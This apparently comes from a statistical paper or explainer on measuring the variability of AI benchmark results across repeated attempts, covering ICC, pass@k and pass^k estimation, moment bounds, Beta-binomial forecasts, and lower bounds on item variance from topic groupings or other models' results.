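Because the ICC is a share of the total variance, it depends on the average score as well as on how often results change. On the hardest GAIA questions, figures from Mustahsan and colleagues imply a within-item variance of about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o. Two attempts at the same question would give different results about 19% of the time for GPT-5 and 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 still had twice the ICC of GPT-4o, and the researchers describe it as dramatically more consistent.

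GPT-4o's results changed less often because it nearly always failed. Its average success rate was 6.6%, so its total variance was only about 0.06, and even a small amount of chance variation made up most of that. GPT-5's average of 44.2% allowed much more variance, both between items and from chance.

High scores can also lower the ICC. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the Llama 70B model averaged 95.3% on GSM8K, with an ICC of about 0.58, and 63.4% on MMLU-Pro, with an ICC of 0.83. Yet by the same calculation, its result would change between two attempts on only about 4% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 8% of MMLU-Pro questions.

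The figure 2w shows how often a repeated attempt will give a different result, while the ICC shows how much knowing the first result improves a prediction of the second. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting both the ICC and the within-item variance alongside accuracy, which lets readers use whichever figure answers their question. They also suggest trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. That rule is hard to defend, because a model could improve on every question and still have a lower ICC. If a model that always passed half of the questions and always failed the rest began passing each failed question half the time, its average would rise from 50% to 75% while its ICC fell from 1 to 0.33.

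### Variation in the difference between two models

Wang reports that when two models' scores on the same questions are compared, *prediction noise*, the chance variation between attempts, is typically larger than *data noise*, the variation between questions. This does not contradict the LeetCode results, in which most of the variance lay between problems, because the ICC describes a single model rather than the difference between two.

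When we subtract one model's success rates from another's, much of the variation between questions cancels out, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. But chance affects each model's attempts independently, so the two within-item variances add.

Two models could each have a spread of 0.16 and a within-item variance of 0.08, as in the mixed case. If the correlation between their success rates is 0.9, the variance of the difference in success rates is 2 × 0.16 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.032. Prediction noise contributes 0.08 + 0.08, or 0.16, which is five times as much, even though each model has an ICC of 0.67.

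Wang found that on MATH500, with about 1,000 attempts per problem, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half that from prediction noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about one sixth. Extra attempts can therefore make a comparison between similar models much more precise, even when they barely narrow the error bar on either model's own score.

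Wang also found that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average accuracy, predicts this noise well on many benchmarks. Its two parameters add up to 1, so its variance is p(1 − p)/2, half of the total variance. The theory therefore implies an ICC of one half for every model, whatever its average accuracy. A model that scored 60% on 500 items would get a different result on about 120 of them in a second run.

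That is a reasonable summary of Wang's pooled results but a poor guess for a particular model. All 14 models in the main LeetCode results had an ICC above one half, while the three smaller models on MuSR were well below that. Wang also notes exceptions, such as a model that guesses at random on questions with four options, where every item has a success rate of 0.25 and the ICC is zero.

### Why the values differ

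Temperature is one cause. Wang tested this on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about short programs. In comparisons between models, chance accounted for more of the variation at a temperature of 0.8, and differences between questions accounted for more at 0.2, while the total variation stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 with two sizes of Llama model. As the temperature rose, the smaller model's success rates moved away from 0 and 1, but the larger model's changed less. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and warn that their ICCs may be higher than they would be at the higher temperatures researchers commonly use to measure pass@k.

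The mix of item difficulty affects the ICC just as much. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and a model has a 50% chance of passing each one, so the ICC is 0. The benchmark's makers then add 250 easy items that the model always passes and 250 hard items that it always fails. The average is still 50%, but the ICC is now 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed. Conversely, removing items that every model passes or every model fails tends to lower the ICC.

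The type of task also matters, because two attempts have more chances to diverge when a task takes an agent dozens of steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the steadier results on GSM8K, where short solutions leave less room for different lines of reasoning. Marking adds variation that doesn't come from the model, but the estimate of w includes it. On LeetCode, about 7% of attempts failed because they exceeded a time limit, and the same code can pass on one submission and fail on another.

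These causes can act together, so the model with the higher ICC on one benchmark may have the lower ICC on another. GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o at every level of GAIA, but a lower one on FRAMES (0.50 against 0.74). Two models can also differ greatly on the same items at the same temperature, as Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen-Turbo did on LeetCode.

Borrowing an ICC from another study can therefore give a very misleading error bar. For a score of 60% on 500 items, an ICC of 0.95 would imply a standard error of 0.5 points for benchmark accuracy, while an ICC of 0.22 would imply 1.9 points, and both ICCs come from the studies above. Zhou and colleagues say that only their method applies elsewhere, not their numbers.

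Some benchmarks already have the necessary data. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which describes a cheaper way to compare coding agents, uses published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. Those results include four attempts per task for each configuration. The paper also notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five public attempts per task. Anyone can estimate w for an agent in these results by counting how often one of two attempts at the same task succeeds and the other fails.

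## What further attempts reveal about the shape of the distribution

Two attempts per item give the mean and the spread of the success rates, but not the shape of their distribution, F. Two benchmarks can have the same mean and spread even though one contains many items that the model never passes and the other contains none. Someone who plans to retry failed items needs to know which kind of benchmark they have.

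### Each attempt adds one moment

The average of p over items is the first *moment* of F, the average of p² is the second, and so on. The spread depends on the first two. With t attempts per item, even an unlimited number of items would determine only the first t moments of F.

To see why there is nothing else, write c for the number of passes in t attempts at an item. The order of the passes doesn't matter, because every order is equally likely once we know p and c. Averaged over items, the probability of c passes is

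**P(c passes) = C(t, c) × E[p^c (1 − p)^(t−c)]**,

where C(t, c) is the number of ways to choose c of the t attempts. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of powers of p, none higher than p^t. With three attempts, for example, the probability of exactly two passes is 3E[p²] − 3E[p³]. If two distributions have the same first t moments, they therefore give every possible set of results the same probability, however many items there are. When t is 1, this is the proof for a single run.

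Some evaluators attempt some items more often than they do others. Peng, Stijven and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* that the largest number of attempts at any item then limits what the results can reveal about the shape of the distribution.

Tian and colleagues prove the other half of the result by giving an unbiased estimate of each moment up to the t-th. The chance that k particular attempts at an item all pass is p^k. So we can take every possible group of k attempts at the item and count the share that contain only passes. Averaging this share over items gives

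**estimate of E[p^k] = the average over items of C(c, k) / C(t, k)**.

Suppose a model passes an item four times out of five. Of the ten possible groups of three attempts, four contain only passes, so the estimate of p³ is 0.4. Cubing the raw pass rate would give 0.8³, or about 0.51. This method overestimates p³ on average, because a chance error above the true pass rate p raises the cube by more than an equal error below it lowers the cube.

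The average of p^k is also the definition of pass^k, so this is the standard estimator of pass^k. Bjarnason and colleagues used it when they looked at groups of five among their ten attempts. The matching estimator of pass@k counts groups that contain only fails:

**estimate of pass@k = 1 − the average over items of C(t − c, k) / C(t, k)**.

Neither formula works with fewer than k attempts, because there are no groups of k to count. A different formula wouldn't help, because both pass^k and pass@k depend on the average of p^k, which fewer than k attempts generally can't determine. Without further assumptions, measuring pass@10 takes at least ten attempts per item.

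Two moments do determine the whole distribution if the spread is zero or has its largest possible value, μ(1 − μ). For example, Tian and colleagues used Norwegian Kennel Club records of about 8,000 litters to study whether the chance of a male puppy varies between litters. Using litters of at least ten puppies, they estimated the first two moments as 0.497 and 0.249, so the estimated spread was close to zero. They couldn't distinguish the distribution from one in which every litter had an even chance. *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data* (Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan, 2025) proves that two trials per unit are enough to test whether all rates are equal, provided there are enough units.

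### Two distributions that three attempts can't separate

Away from those extremes, very different distributions can have the same low moments. Suppose under F₁, half the items have a success rate of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. Under F₂, the model always fails one eighth of the items, always passes another eighth, and has an even chance on the remaining three quarters.

| | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|
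| Average of p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of p² | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Average of p³ | 0.21875 | 0.21875 |
| Average of p⁴ | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| pass@10 | 97% | 87% |
| pass^10 | 3% | 13% |

F₁ and F₂ have the same first three moments, so three attempts per item can't distinguish them. Under either distribution, a model would solve about 109 of 500 items three times, 141 twice, 141 once and 109 never. But with ten attempts per item, it would leave 3% of the items unsolved under F₁ and 13% under F₂.

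A fourth attempt at each item would usually distinguish F₁ from F₂. About 105 of the 500 items would pass exactly two of their four attempts under F₁, compared with about 141 under F₂, and chance would typically change either number by only about ten. However, other pairs of distributions have the same first four moments, and four attempts can't distinguish those.

Peng and colleagues point out that the known moments still imply bounds on the distribution, even without any assumption about its shape. In this example, F₁ and F₂ happen to give the two extreme values of pass@10, so any distribution with the same first three moments has a pass@10 between 87% and 97%.

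We can prove this with two cubic curves. The share of items still unsolved after ten attempts is the average of (1 − p)^10. One cubic touches this curve at p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 and lies below it everywhere else between 0 and 1. Because a cubic has no power above p³, its average is the same for every distribution with these three moments. That average is 2.8%, the unsolved share under F₁, so no such distribution can have a smaller unsolved share. Another cubic meets the curve at 0 and 1, touches it at 0.5 and lies above it everywhere else in that range. Its average is 12.6%, the unsolved share under F₂, so no such distribution can have a larger one.

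### How closely we can recover the shape

Since t attempts don't determine F exactly, we need to know how far an estimate must be from the truth. Researchers usually measure this with the *earth mover's distance*, also called the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth spread between 0 and 1, the earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. Turning F₂ into F₁ means moving every item's success rate by 0.25, so the distance between them is 0.25.

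*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why earth mover's distance suits the problem. Suppose every item has a success rate of 0.5. One estimate puts all the rates at 0.45, and another puts half at 0 and half at 1. Their earth mover's distances from the true rates are 0.05 and 0.5, so the first estimate is clearly better. Total variation, another common measure, gives both estimates the worst possible score because neither puts any items at exactly 0.5.

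The simplest estimate of F is the list of raw pass rates. Its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, and adding items doesn't reduce it. If every item has a success rate of 0.5, the raw rates differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.12 after ten attempts and 0.06 after 40.

Tian and colleagues do better by estimating the first t moments and then searching for a distribution that matches them. With enough items, the error of this method is at most of order 1/t, because two distributions with the same first t moments give the same average for every polynomial up to degree t. Such polynomials can approximate any function that isn't too steep to within about 1/t, and the earth mover's distance depends only on the averages of such functions. Ignoring constants, going from 5 attempts to 20 halves the error of the raw pass rates and cuts this method's error to a quarter.

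No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than the order of 1/t for every distribution. Tian and colleagues show that for any t there are two distributions with the same first t moments that are more than 1/(2t) apart. No method can distinguish them from t attempts per item, so its error must exceed 1/(4t) for at least one of them. With five attempts, this worst-case error is more than 0.05, or five percentage points of success rate for the average item, even with unlimited items. With three attempts, the formula gives a minimum of only 0.083, but F₁ and F₂ are 0.25 apart, so any estimate must be at least 0.125 from one of them.

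Real distributions may be easier to recover than the worst case. Tian and colleagues tested their method on 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records of whether it left 15 minutes or more late. Using six or ten records per flight, they recovered a distribution of delay probabilities very close to the one from the full records.

But matching moments takes many items. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) explains that using t ordinary moments to reach an error of order 1/t requires knowing those moments to within about 1/2^t. For ten moments, that is about 0.001. With N items, an estimated moment can have a standard error as large as 0.5/√N, so reaching that precision could take about 260,000 items.

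Vinayak and colleagues studied *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. They proved that its error is also of order 1/t when t is at most about log N, where N is the number of items. For larger t, matching all t moments fails because the high moments are too noisy, but maximum likelihood achieves an error of order 1/√(t log N), which is the best possible. They proved this for t up to about N^(2/9), and Musco and colleagues later extended the range to about N^(1/4).

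These results describe what happens as N becomes very large, and they leave out constants that could matter a lot for a benchmark of 500 items. Maximum likelihood is also subject to the moment limit. Vinayak and colleagues note that many distributions can fit the counts equally well, so the one a program reports may be an arbitrary choice among them.

### When there are only a few different success rates

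An assumption about F can make up for missing moments. One option is to assume that the items fall into a few groups, with every item in a group having the same success rate. The statistician W. R. Blischke showed in the 1960s that if there are at most m different rates, 2m − 1 attempts per item are enough to identify the rates and the share of items at each. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the m rates and m − 1 of the shares, because the shares must sum to 1.

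Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove a much more general version that doesn't require pass/fail results. They also show that 2m − 2 observations per group aren't always enough.

Under this assumption, three attempts would identify F₁, which has two different rates, but only because the assumption rules out F₂, which has three. If F₂ were the true distribution, someone who assumed two groups would fit the results of three attempts perfectly but overestimate pass@10 by ten points. They would need five attempts to allow for three groups.

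### Assuming a Beta distribution

It is more common to assume that the success rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. If they do, the number of passes at each item follows a *beta-binomial* distribution:

**P(c passes) = C(t, c) × B(a + c, b + t − c) / B(a, b)**,

where B is the Beta function, a standard function available in any statistics program. To fit the model, we choose the a and b that make the observed counts most probable.

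Fitting a Beta distribution to the items' success rates requires at least two attempts per item. A single run gives only the mean, a/(a + b), which is 0.6 for Beta(0.3, 0.2), Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20). We could fix a + b in advance, as in Wang's Beta(p, 1 − p) pattern, but then the spread would come from that assumption, not the data. With two attempts we can also estimate the ICC, which is 1/(a + b + 1) for a Beta distribution, and the mean and ICC together determine a and b.

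In the mixed case, two runs give a mean of 0.6 and an ICC of 0.67, so a + b is 0.5, a is 0.3 and b is 0.2. The fitted distribution then gives pass^k and pass@k for any k:

pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

1 − pass@k = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt passes (or fails) if all earlier attempts did the same. In the mixed case, the chance of failing the first attempt is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. After one fail, the chance of another is 1.2/1.5, or 80%, because the items that failed are mostly hard ones. From two attempts per item, the formula predicts a pass@10 of 81%, a pass@100 of 90% and a pass@1,000 of 95%.

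These predictions are correct because the success rates in the mixed case follow a Beta distribution. F₁ and F₂ from the earlier example are not Beta distributions, but both have a mean of 0.5 and an ICC of 0.25. The Beta distribution with that mean and ICC is Beta(1.5, 1.5). It also has the same third moment as F₁ and F₂, so after three attempts per item it fits as well as either of them.

| Distribution | Share passing all of three attempts | pass@10 | pass@100 |
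|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 21.9% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 21.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| F₂ | 21.9% | 87.4% | 87.5% |

If F₁ is true, the Beta forecast for ten attempts is about three points too low. If F₂ is true, the forecast is seven points too high for ten attempts and 12 points too high for 100. Neither error can be detected from the results of three attempts.

Peng and colleagues also describe a more flexible family of distributions than the Beta, built from splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simple pieces. Like the Beta, this family has a fixed number of parameters, so a limited number of attempts can be enough to identify a distribution within it, as long as there aren't too many parameters for the available moments.

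### Why the hardest items control pass@k

Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that, over repeated attempts at mathematics problems, the negative logarithm of pass@k falls as a *power law*, in proportion to k raised to some negative power. For large k, this quantity is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated attempts to make models answer harmful requests.

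Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is surprising. If a single item has success rate p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, far faster than a power law. An item with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of being unsolved after ten attempts, but only a 0.003% chance after 100.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to the distribution of success rates. After k attempts, the items still unsolved are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. As k grows, the model soon solves the easier items, and further progress depends on how many items have lower success rates. They prove that, for large k, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−a) if the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(a−1) near zero. They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

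A Beta(a, b) distribution has this form near zero, with a as the exponent. In the mixed case, a is 0.3, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unsolved share, from 19% after ten attempts to 10% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. If a were 1, each tenfold increase would divide the unsolved share by about ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against data from both earlier studies, which tested Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and several leading models of the time on 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the theory predicts. The distributions of single-attempt success rates generally had the tail near zero that the explanation requires.

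Llama 3 8B Instruct was the one exception, and it supports the explanation. Its curve fell faster than any power law. Every harmful request had succeeded at least once within the available attempts, so this model had no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues then used the theorem to estimate the exponent by fitting a distribution to the success rates, instead of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. On simulated data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error by a factor of about ten. But they note that with 1,000 attempts per item, it is hard to measure success rates below about one in 1,000. The evaluator knows roughly how many items have rates that low but not the exact rates, which, according to the theorem, determine pass@k for very large k.

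### Predicting pass@k from fewer attempts

Researchers have usually forecast pass@k by calculating it for small k, plotting the results on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The plotted points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much less precise than others. The true curve also may not be a power law.

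The first few attempts may show the wrong slope, even if the curve eventually becomes a straight line. Suppose most items in a benchmark are fairly easy and a few are extremely hard. At first the unsolved share drops quickly as the model solves the easy items. A line through those points predicts that the share will keep dropping quickly, but the decline slows once mostly hard items remain. In the experiments by Kazdan and colleagues, some of these lines predicted pass rates above 100%.

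They instead fitted a beta-binomial distribution to the counts and tested it on competitive programming, mathematics and harmful requests, using existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 items per dataset. In one comparison, each forecasting method could use 10,000 attempts in total for a dataset, or roughly 50 to 100 per item, and its forecasts were checked against the full data. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets. Schaeffer and colleagues had fitted a distribution by first sorting the raw pass rates into ranges, and forecasts from that method were consistently too low for large k.

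Kazdan and colleagues also distributed the attempts differently, always choosing an item with the fewest passes so far, so that most attempts go to the hardest items. This makes sense for pass@k because learning whether an easy item has a success rate of 25% or 75% barely changes the forecast. This method helped in simulations with a few very hard items, but they found it difficult to isolate its effect in the real data.

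More attempts won't necessarily remove the error from assuming a Beta distribution. As the number of attempts at a fixed set of items grows, the fitted parameters a and b converge to those of the best-fitting Beta distribution, whose pass@k may still differ from the benchmark's. An evaluator with that many attempts could avoid this error by estimating pass@k directly for any k up to the number of attempts per item.

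### Five attempts compared with eighty

Most evaluators can afford far fewer than 50 attempts per item. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) tested how well five attempts can predict the results of 60. It used existing data on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 attempts at every item. Eighty of the pairs came from one collection of mathematics competitions and 20 from another. The other four used 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge.

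They fitted a mixture of one to four Beta distributions, each with its own a, b and share of the items. They chose the number of distributions using a standard statistical criterion that favors a better fit but penalizes extra parameters. They then compared the mixture's forecasts with those of a naive method that treats each item's raw pass rate as its true success rate. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, using five attempts per item.

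| Data | Items per benchmark | pass@60, naive | pass@60, fitted | pass^60, naive | pass^60, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mathematics collection | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| Second mathematics collection | 30–53 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| SuperGPQA | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

The naive method does badly because it treats an item that failed all five attempts as impossible and one that passed all five as certain, so it underestimates pass@60 and overestimates pass^60. The fitted distribution allows for the likelihood that some of those items would eventually give a different result. Its errors were much smaller on SuperGPQA, probably because thousands of items determine a and b more precisely than 30 do, although the models and the difficulty of the questions also differed.

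Estimates from small benchmarks also have wide error bars. For 20 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Tironi and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from five attempts per problem. All intervals for pass@60 and pass^60 contained the value calculated from 80 attempts, but they were 25 to 30 points wide on average. They are wide because they describe performance on similar problems as well as on these 30.

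Once the number of attempts reached k, the direct estimators were more accurate than the fitted distribution. In the first mathematics collection, the direct estimator's average error was 0.9 points for pass@k and 1.0 for pass^k, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the fitted distribution. The comparison somewhat favors the direct estimators, because the reference values came from applying the same formulas to all 80 attempts, including the ones under test. The direct estimators' measured error at 80 attempts is therefore always zero. But they are also unbiased whatever the shape of F, so Tironi and colleagues are right to recommend direct estimates for k up to the number of attempts and a fitted distribution only for larger k.

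The number of attempts per item limits how many moments can be estimated, and so how many Beta distributions can be fitted. A mixture of two has five parameters, so it needs at least five attempts per item, and a mixture of three needs eight. With five attempts, a single Beta scored best on the criterion for every SuperGPQA dataset. With 35 or more, a mixture of at least two scored best in three quarters of cases. The single Beta was a useful approximation, but five attempts per item were not enough to show that it was too simple.

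### Where the forecast depends on the assumed tail

The results for k = 60 are encouraging, but they don't show that a fitted Beta distribution can predict what happens after thousands of attempts. That prediction depends on items with success rates too low to detect in a few attempts.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and a model has a 0.1% success rate on 50 of them. If the model attempts each of those 50 ten times, there is a 61% chance that it passes none of them, just as if they were impossible. But after 1,000 attempts at each, it would have solved about 32. Pass@1,000 would therefore be more than six points higher than if all 50 were impossible.

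A fitted Beta distribution always gives a definite forecast for items that failed every attempt, but the forecast is based mostly on other items. The numbers of items that passed once, twice or three times determine a and b, and the formula extends the same curve down to a success rate of zero. If the real distribution changes shape below the lowest success rate that the attempts can detect, the fit won't show it.

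Broken items, which no correct solution can pass, are a likely cause of such a change. A Beta distribution or a mixture of Betas gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. If 5% of the items are broken, the true pass@k cannot exceed 95%. Adding a share of impossible items to the model would allow for this, but with only a few attempts per item, it is hard to tell impossible items from very hard ones.

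Forecasts of pass^k have the same problem with items that the model almost always passes. Fifty items with a success rate of 99.9% would probably show no failures in ten attempts each, but the model would have only a 37% chance of passing a given item 1,000 times in a row. A company that wants to estimate how often an agent will fail over a year of use needs to know about this high end of the distribution.

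Evaluators can check a forecast by fitting the distribution to some of their attempts and predicting the rest, as both Kazdan and colleagues and Tironi and colleagues did. This can't test forecasts beyond the number of attempts they have. Tironi and colleagues could test forecasts for up to 80 attempts, and only on mathematics and science questions. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per item, so they couldn't measure success rates below about one in 10,000. They note that leading AI companies may need to predict rare behavior over far more attempts than that.

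The assumed tail matters less when few items have failed every attempt. If a model has solved 96% of a large benchmark's items at least once in five attempts, pass@k for any larger k must be between about 96% and 100%, whatever the shape of F. In the mixed case, 24% of the items are still unsolved after five attempts, so pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 76% to nearly 100% if we know only that figure. The Beta forecast of 95% is much more precise, mostly because we assumed a shape for F.

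## What can be learned without repeating attempts

A second attempt at each item is the most direct way to measure how much success rates vary between items, but evaluators can't always run one. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or the tasks may cost too much. A single task on some agent benchmarks can easily cost hundreds of dollars, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

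Evaluators who run each item once usually have information besides the scores, such as each item's topic and how other models did on it. This information gives only a lower limit on how much success rates vary between items, unless evaluators can read the answer probabilities directly. To get a single value from it, they also have to assume how success depends on the model's ability and the item's difficulty.

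### Differences between groups of items

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has equal numbers of algebra, geometry and number theory problems. A model passes 90% of the algebra problems, 60% of the geometry problems and 30% of the number theory problems. Its average score is 60%, but its success rate can't be 60% on every problem.

By the law of total variance, the spread is the variance between the groups' average success rates plus the average variance within groups. The variance within groups can't be negative, so

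**σ² ≥ the average over items of (μ_g − μ)²**,

where μ_g is the average success rate of the item's group. Here that gives (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.06. The largest possible spread at this average is 0.24, so at least a quarter of the total variance lies between items. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.24, because one run doesn't show how much success rates vary within each topic.

Even this weak limit narrows some of the earlier ranges. The within-item variance is at most 0.18, so with 500 items the standard error of benchmark accuracy is at most 1.9 points instead of 2.2. Applying Jensen's inequality within each topic raises the lowest possible pass^5 from 8% to 22% and lowers the highest possible pass@5 from 99% to 94%.

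The groups must not depend on the marks from this run. If we put passed items in one group and failed items in another, the formula gives 0.24 for any model that scores 60%. Trying dozens of groupings and keeping the one with the largest differences causes a milder version of the same problem.

Small groups also inflate the result, because their pass rates vary by chance. Suppose every item has a success rate of 0.6, and a benchmark divides its 500 items into 50 topics of ten. The topics' pass rates would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so most would fall between 30% and 90%. Their variance would be about 0.024, although the true spread is zero. We can correct for this by subtracting the average of m(1 − m)/(n − 1) from the variance, where m is a group's pass rate and n is its number of items. The correction needs at least two items per group. If every item is its own group,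 n − 1 is zero, and a single run gives no information about the spread.

Success rates can differ a lot between real groups of items. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten inexpensive models could find 95 known security flaws in real software. Each model scanned the code four times. In at least one scan, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. If we treat the four scans as one attempt by a larger system, and assume one model had the median result in each language, its spread would be at least about 0.04 after the correction, out of a possible 0.25.

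A large gap between groups doesn't guarantee a useful lower limit on the spread. In an analysis using only the first attempt at each item, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Because most items were reasoning items, the 37-point gap implies only that the spread is at least about 0.018, roughly a tenth of the possible 0.17.

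How much of the spread can be seen also depends on how the items are grouped. NIST estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 models and found that chemistry questions were particularly difficult. But the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Grouping by subject would therefore reveal some of the spread, while grouping by those labels would reveal very little. Even subject groups can miss most of it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributed 7.7% of the variance in the estimated average on the knowledge test MMLU to differences between categories and 72.2% to differences between items in the same category.

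### Another model's results on the same items

Molenberghs, Verbeke and colleagues explain in *A Family of Generalized Linear Models for Repeated Measures* (2011) that purely binary data can reveal extra variation only if they have a hierarchy, such as several measurements of each patient. Different models' attempts at the same item also form a hierarchy, with the item in place of the patient. *Hierarchical approaches for flexible and interpretable binary regression models* (2019) describes how an effect shared by several observations makes them positively correlated, although each is still an ordinary Bernoulli variable.

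Suppose models A and B each attempt every item once. On a given item, their attempts are independent, so both pass with probability p_A × p_B. Averaging over items gives E[p_A p_B], and therefore

Cov(x_A, x_B) = E[p_A p_B] − μ_A μ_B = **Cov(p_A, p_B)**.

The covariance of A's and B's marks equals the covariance of their success rates, because A's luck on an item is unrelated to B's. If B had exactly the same success rates as A, the covariance would be σ_A², and B's run would be as good as a second run of A.

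B's success rates will usually be different, but they still imply a lower limit for A's spread. The square of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, so Cov² ≤ σ_A² σ_B². We don't know σ_B², but it is at most μ_B(1 − μ_B). It follows that

**σ_A² ≥ Cov² / (μ_B(1 − μ_B))**.

For example, suppose both models pass 60% of 500 items, and 46% of the items pass with both:

| | B passes | B fails |
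|---|---|---|
| A passes | 230 | 70 |
| A fails | 70 | 130 |

If the two models' success rates were unrelated, both models would pass only 36% of items, but they both passed 46%. The covariance of their success rates is therefore 0.46 − 0.36 = 0.10, so the variance of A's success rates across items is at least 0.10²/0.24, or 0.042.

This is the same as the group bound, with items grouped by whether B passed them. The grouping is valid because B's results don't depend on chance in A's run. A passed 77% of the items that B passed and 35% of the items that B failed. Weighted by the number of items in each group, those two pass rates have a variance of 0.042.

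These counts alone cannot give a lower limit higher than 0.042 for A's spread. The spread is exactly 0.042 if B is polarised and A has a success rate of 77% on every item B passes and 35% on every item B fails. It could be as high as 0.24 if A and B are both polarised, with 230 items that both always pass.

We can also express the limit through the correlation between the two models' marks, which is 0.10/0.24, or 0.42. The product of their ICCs must be at least the square of this correlation, 0.17. Each model's ICC is therefore at least 0.17, and at least one is 0.42 or higher, though we can't tell which. If Anthropic's reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models came from single attempts, they would imply a minimum ICC of 0.09 to 0.49 for each model.

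The covariance in the example is also subject to sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.01 for 500 items. Using the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.08, would reduce the limit on A's spread from 0.042 to 0.027.

A model with similar strengths, such as an earlier version of A, will usually give a more useful limit than an unrelated model. If the covariance is zero, the limit is zero. This can happen even when both models are polarised, if they succeed on different items.

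The method assumes that only the items link the two models' results. If an outage interrupted both runs at the same items, the covariance would include its effect, and the limit could be too high.

### A table of many models and items

Leaderboards often have results for dozens of models on the same items. We can arrange these results in a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and one mark in each cell.

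*Item response theory* is the standard way to analyze such tables in educational testing. Its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives each model i an ability θ_i and each item j a difficulty β_j, and assumes that

**P(model i passes item j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))**.

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of passing is 50%. A model with an ability of 1 would have an 88% chance on an item with a difficulty of −1 and a 12% chance on an item with a difficulty of 3. More flexible versions, which Stanford AIMS Lab covers in an online textbook on AI measurement, also account for how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones and how easy it is to guess.

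A *generalized linear mixed model* can use the same formula. It treats the abilities and difficulties as random draws, usually from normal distributions, and estimates how much each varies. Keller and colleagues recommend this kind of model in the NIST report, partly because the estimated difficulties can help evaluators find questions that may be faulty.

With enough models, one attempt per cell is sufficient to measure *shared difficulty*, which is how hard an item is for models in general. An item that 90% of models pass is easier for them than one that 20% pass. The variance of this shared component is the average covariance between pairs of models, so estimating it applies the two-model method to every pair in the table.

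Difficulty can be strongly shared between models. When Simecek and colleagues gave the models a summary of the code's security context, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and none found 11 others. If each model had found as many flaws as it did, but independently of the other models, we would expect less than one flaw in each category.

### A model's own strengths look like chance

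The Rasch model assumes that an AI model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the AI model's overall ability and the item's difficulty, which is the same for every model. But an AI model may have memorized one question, or have a persistent misunderstanding that makes it fail another. These *model-by-item effects* contribute to the spread of that model's success rates across items.

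Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of the textbook, splits the total variance of the marks in the table into four parts:

total variance = models + items + model-by-item effects + chance.

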